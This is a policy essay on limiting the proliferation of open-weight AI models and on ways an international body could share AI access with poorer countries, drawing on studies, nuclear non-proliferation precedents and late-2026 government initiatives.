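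In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Lopez Conte (2026) warns of a growing risk that open-source AI will spread among malicious groups outside any state's control, and says that policy has not kept up. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* describes a project on whether existing arms control agreements could help. Those agreements mostly bind governments, which can let in inspectors and lose privileges if they cheat, but an armed group that has downloaded a model is not a party to them.

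Özcan and colleagues propose deciding model by model, using tiers of release in which a developer opens a model further only with credible evidence that the risks are under control. A translation model might be released at once, while a model that can write attacks would stay behind an API until defences improved. This fits the evidence better than a rule for or against all open weights, since most of what a poor country needs does not require the most dangerous capabilities. But tiers work only if every capable developer uses them, and Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. For example, GLM-5.3 came out while Anthropic was still vetting users of a model with similar abilities.

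### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A technical compromise would be to publish models that never learned the dangerous material. Most safeguards only teach a model not to use what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

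Filtering dangerous information out of the training data is probably the most durable safeguard anyone has shown for open weights, but it leaves a large gap, because the filtered models could still use such information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The models tested also had only 6.9 billion weights, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. A vaccine laboratory might need some of the missing biology.

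Filtering training data looks less promising for preventing hacking than for withholding dangerous recipes, because Mythos's hacking skill grew out of general ability, not specific knowledge that a developer could leave out. A developer could remove every manual on breaking into computers and still produce a model that notices mistakes in programs. Removing code from the training data as well would eliminate much of the reason to share the model.

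### What states can still control

Export controls can do little about a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hardware is one of these. The American chip rule of November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are. This may slow the development of future open models.

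Governments can also refuse to buy models. According to Sharma, every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has passed works through government purchasing. One example is an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems. She doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections in case they do. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation.

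Acting before publication is most effective, which for most of the leading open models means acting in China. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source and for AI to stay secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. Sharma writes that the government is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese companies' most advanced models.

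Countries that already have a Chinese model would keep it, but such controls could give Beijing a say over future releases. A country planning its health service around Chinese open models would be wise to assume that new releases might stop.

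## On what terms could an international body share access?

A developer can suddenly cut off people who use its model as a service, but people who have downloaded the model's weights can keep it permanently. An international body could share models in either way, or share something other than a model. The right choice depends on why it is sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, describes three motives. One is economic growth in poorer countries. Another is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs without undue foreign control. The third is that governments that host the leading AI companies may have geopolitical aims, such as winning customers and allies or persuading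 other countries to adopt safety standards.

These motives can conflict. If a country comes to depend on an American model, Washington gains influence over that country, which serves the geopolitical motive but defeats self-determination.

### Resources, access or money

Dennis and colleagues then list what a body could share, starting with the resources for developing AI: computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models. Some are nearly harmless. For example, a collection of texts in a neglected language helps a local university far more than it helps a hacker. Computing power is riskier because its owner can use it to train or run almost any model. Nobody can take back knowledge of training methods once it is shared. Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider can reduce or withdraw computing power it supplies through the cloud, and could check what kind of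 work its customers do with it.

Sharing resources does the most for self-determination. Growth may come slowly, because each resource is of little use without the others. A country with a new data centre still needs engineers, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Leading states may also object to equipping possible geopolitical rivals.

Access to finished systems can help growth sooner. The danger depends on the model and the controls around it, ranging from very little for an app that identifies crop diseases to a great deal for the weights of a model that can write cyberattacks. Price is also an obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Regional discounts would help, although customers elsewhere might claim them by disguising their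 location. API access does not provide self-determination, because the provider still decides what the model will do and who may use it.

Sharing money does not by itself spread dangerous capabilities, though a government could spend it on chips. AI companies could promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, an idea called the Windfall Clause. Governments could tax AI profits to pay for more foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends abroad. But Clare, Manning and Dennis note in their summary of the full report that money may do little for a country's self-determination or its part in developing AI. Money is also hard to raise. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations' target for foreign aid.

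Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health, farming and public services, which have clear benefits and few risks. This would probably do more good for most people than access to a frontier model. But it would not cover protective work such as finding software flaws, which takes a strong general-purpose model.

### A purchaser, a custodian or a club

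An international body could buy frontier AI access for poorer countries, hold the technology itself, or limit access to states that accept certain rules. Each design has a precedent or has been proposed in detail.

| | Purchaser | Custodian | Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Nuclear fuel bank; Atomic Development Authority | "Chips for Peace"; Secure Chips Agreement |
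| What it hands over | Paid use of companies' models | Use of a model that it holds | Chips, use of models, money |
| To whom | Poorer countries | States that accept its inspections | Member states |
| On what condition | Low income, and the developer's rules of use | Peaceful use | Safety regulation at home and non-proliferation |
| Can anyone take it back? | Yes, the developer or its government can | Yes, unless the weights leave its computers | Future chips and services, but not copied weights |

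Gavi pools donors' money to buy vaccines for lower-income countries, which pay a growing share as they get richer. An AI purchaser could likewise bargain over price, privacy and languages on behalf of many small health ministries at once. Ho and colleagues wanted the Collaborative to work with local businesses, charities and governments to learn what people needed, and a purchaser could write those needs into its contracts. It could also vet hospitals too small to interest a developer. Since it would never hold model weights, it would add little risk of theft.

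Access to an AI model is less reliable than a delivered vaccine, because a developer can close an account at any time, whereas a clinic can use a dose it has received whatever the manufacturer does next. An international purchaser would therefore need suppliers in several countries. With contracts only in the United States, it could have done nothing for its members in June 2026, when the American government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models.

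The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, runs a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, a reserve of low-enriched uranium for states that cannot buy reactor fuel in the usual way. A state must pay for the fuel and accept the agency's inspections. The reserve gives states less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs. An AI equivalent would guarantee members a basic service if their supplier cut them off, so fewer would feel they had to build or download their own model.

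The Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have gone much further. It would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, while nations carried on the safer work under licence. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before the controls began, and the plan failed. A similar authority for AI would hold the strongest models and decide how members could use them. The leading country would again have to give up its lead, or the others would have to trust that country not to use it. The authority's computers would also be a very attractive target for thieves.

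*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies but open to most states that accept its rules. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement, partly through export controls on chips. Poorer members could choose among benefits such as subsidised access, help adapting models, reserved computing power or cash. The club could expel a state that broke the rules and cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

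Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes dividing a similar task between two institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check compliance and promote access to AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states the agency had found compliant. The agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states outside the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

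O'Keefe warns that a state could join, collect computing equipment and model weights, and then leave with them. A club should therefore mostly share things that lose their value unless the club renews them. Chips partly meet this condition if, as Belfield expects, new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. For the same reason, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty, would restrict sales of chip-making machinery more strictly than sales of chips, because a country that left the treaty could use the machinery to keep producing chips for years.

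### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

An international body that gave out model weights would have less control over them than a nuclear fuel bank has over its fuel. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a fuel bank can punish a state that breaks the rules by refusing the next delivery. Weights do not wear out with use, so the body could refuse only the next model. Inspectors can also measure how much fuel a country has, but an inventory of weights would show nothing missing after a theft, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place.

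The comparison with a fuel bank works better for computing time than for model weights. A provider can count the hours a ministry uses and stop supplying them, and the ministry cannot store unused hours for later. API access is similar, apart from the risk of distillation. A fuel bank for AI should therefore supply computing time or API access and keep the weights.

Belfield accepts that a trained model is intangible but argues that training one depends on physical resources, namely enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and chips from a very concentrated industry. Each type of equipment covered by the nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Belfield and co-authors estimated that only about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to need controls.

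This is a good reply about who can train the next frontier model, but it doesn't address copies of existing ones. It also depends on frontier training still needing vastly more computing power. Belfield says that better algorithms, or ways of spreading training across many sites, would weaken the case for these institutions. The computing power needed for any given capability also keeps falling, so chip controls could slow its spread but would have to cover ever smaller data centres to keep slowing it.

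O'Keefe also concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A mistaken refusal would therefore hurt many more legitimate users. Inspections would also take time to develop. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but states did not settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

### Would countries need it, offer it or accept it?

An international body would add most by arranging protective access to models that companies hold back, and could leave ordinary chatbots to the market. By early 2025 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2, and API prices were falling, so the market might make such a body redundant. Dennis and colleagues reply that about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access, and that moderate use of a leading API cost about 9 percent of monthly income per head in India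 and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Cheap open models have since weakened the argument about price. But the market only provides what companies are willing to sell. When Anthropic held Mythos back in April 2026, access depended on the company's own vetting.

Leading states may refuse to share those models. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when the technology matters most strategically. They also note that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including its rival China's, to prevent collisions. Sharing repairs to widely used software is similar. Sharing a model that finds new flaws is harder, because a government may want to exploit the flaws in a rival's software before anyone repairs them.

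Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that poorer countries supply genetic material for medical research but usually don't get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics, in return. They suggest that India could demand better terms on AI because it is a large market for American companies, and OpenAI's second largest. Small countries don't have that leverage alone, which is a good reason for them to buy together.

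Conditions on access can become coercive. A leading state could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. It could also threaten to withdraw models that a country's public services rely on. Dennis and colleagues cite the NPT as a warning, since its safety rules also created a lasting inequality between states with and without nuclear weapons. Belfield admits that a Secure Chips Agreement would invite the same complaint.

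O'Keefe proposes letting the recipients help write the terms from the beginning. That would improve the agreement but not guarantee that a powerful state kept to it. The agreement could also allow withdrawal without notice only for serious misuse, with an independent panel checking the evidence. A government that believed it faced an emergency might still ignore the panel, so poorer members would be wise to keep an open model ready as a backup.

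States outside a club can also use open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts spreading the ability to develop and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories as a benefit of open weights. But open models also make expulsion from a club less of a threat. If they are only months behind the frontier, as British government tests of hacking ability found in July 2026, a state that refuses the club's rules loses only a few months. It also loses its supply of advanced chips, which matters a lot if it wants a national AI industry but much less if it only wants to run one downloaded model.

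Middle-sized economies might also build their own frontier models. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States at about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15 percent and the European Union at 5 percent. It argues that middle-sized economies could still develop competitive models by pooling computers, talent and data. A buyer would then have another supplier to bargain with, but more model weights would need protection.

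### Combining access with non-proliferation

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* tries to combine these aims in one arrangement. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), at the University of Oxford and elsewhere, define benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The three parts of their framework are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology while building the capacity to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. This is more realistic than adding safety restrictions later, because one agreement can give a country access to some models and offer money or training in place of those too dangerous to share.

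A companion post, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), proposes public AI infrastructure that would host multilingual models, give developers computing credits and train government staff. The first hub might run on India's national supercomputers. Companies could pool patents or license their technology on easier terms in poorer countries, as some have done with medicines. Countries could also form coalitions around a shared need, such as computing power, instead of negotiating as a rich bloc and a poor one.

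The post recommends that governments commit to open-weight models. This conflicts only slightly with non-proliferation for the efficient, multilingual models it describes, such as Nigeria's N-ATLAS. The conflict would become serious if countries used the same infrastructure to distribute frontier weights, so the body would need a rule about which models are too capable to publish.

### What governments offer in late 2026

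The American AI Exports Program is the most commercial of the current efforts. President Trump ordered it created in July 2025 to promote packages of American chips, data centres, models and applications, which groups of companies assemble and sell abroad with government support. It could bring good systems to countries that can pay or borrow. But it exists to extend American technological influence, and the packages remain subject to American export controls. It is not required to serve the poorest countries, and buyers get no say in how the United States uses those controls.

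The United Nations has the widest membership but little AI access to share. Dennis and colleagues had hoped its Global Dialogue on AI Governance might become a place to negotiate benefit sharing. At the first meeting, which ended in Geneva on 7 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for greater access for the billions of people AI has left out. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes appeals to narrow the digital divide and cooperate on technology, but no scheme for supplying models or computing power. In late September, developing countries were still asking for a bigger role in writing the rules, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

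Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The beneficial use provisions could lead to shared access, but the proposal is mainly about keeping humans in control of AI. Its safety commitments resemble those in O'Keefe's bargain, but it does not offer poorer countries chips or models in return for joining.

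China launched its own membership organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). China's earlier Global AI Governance Initiative, from 2023, had promised poorer countries infrastructure and access to AI products. The new organisation has members and the backing of a leading AI power, which makes it the closest of the four in outline to the Collaborative. But Ho and colleagues wanted a coalition that rivals could regard as neutral. Rivals will find it hard to see this organisation that way, because China launched it while competing with the United States for influence.
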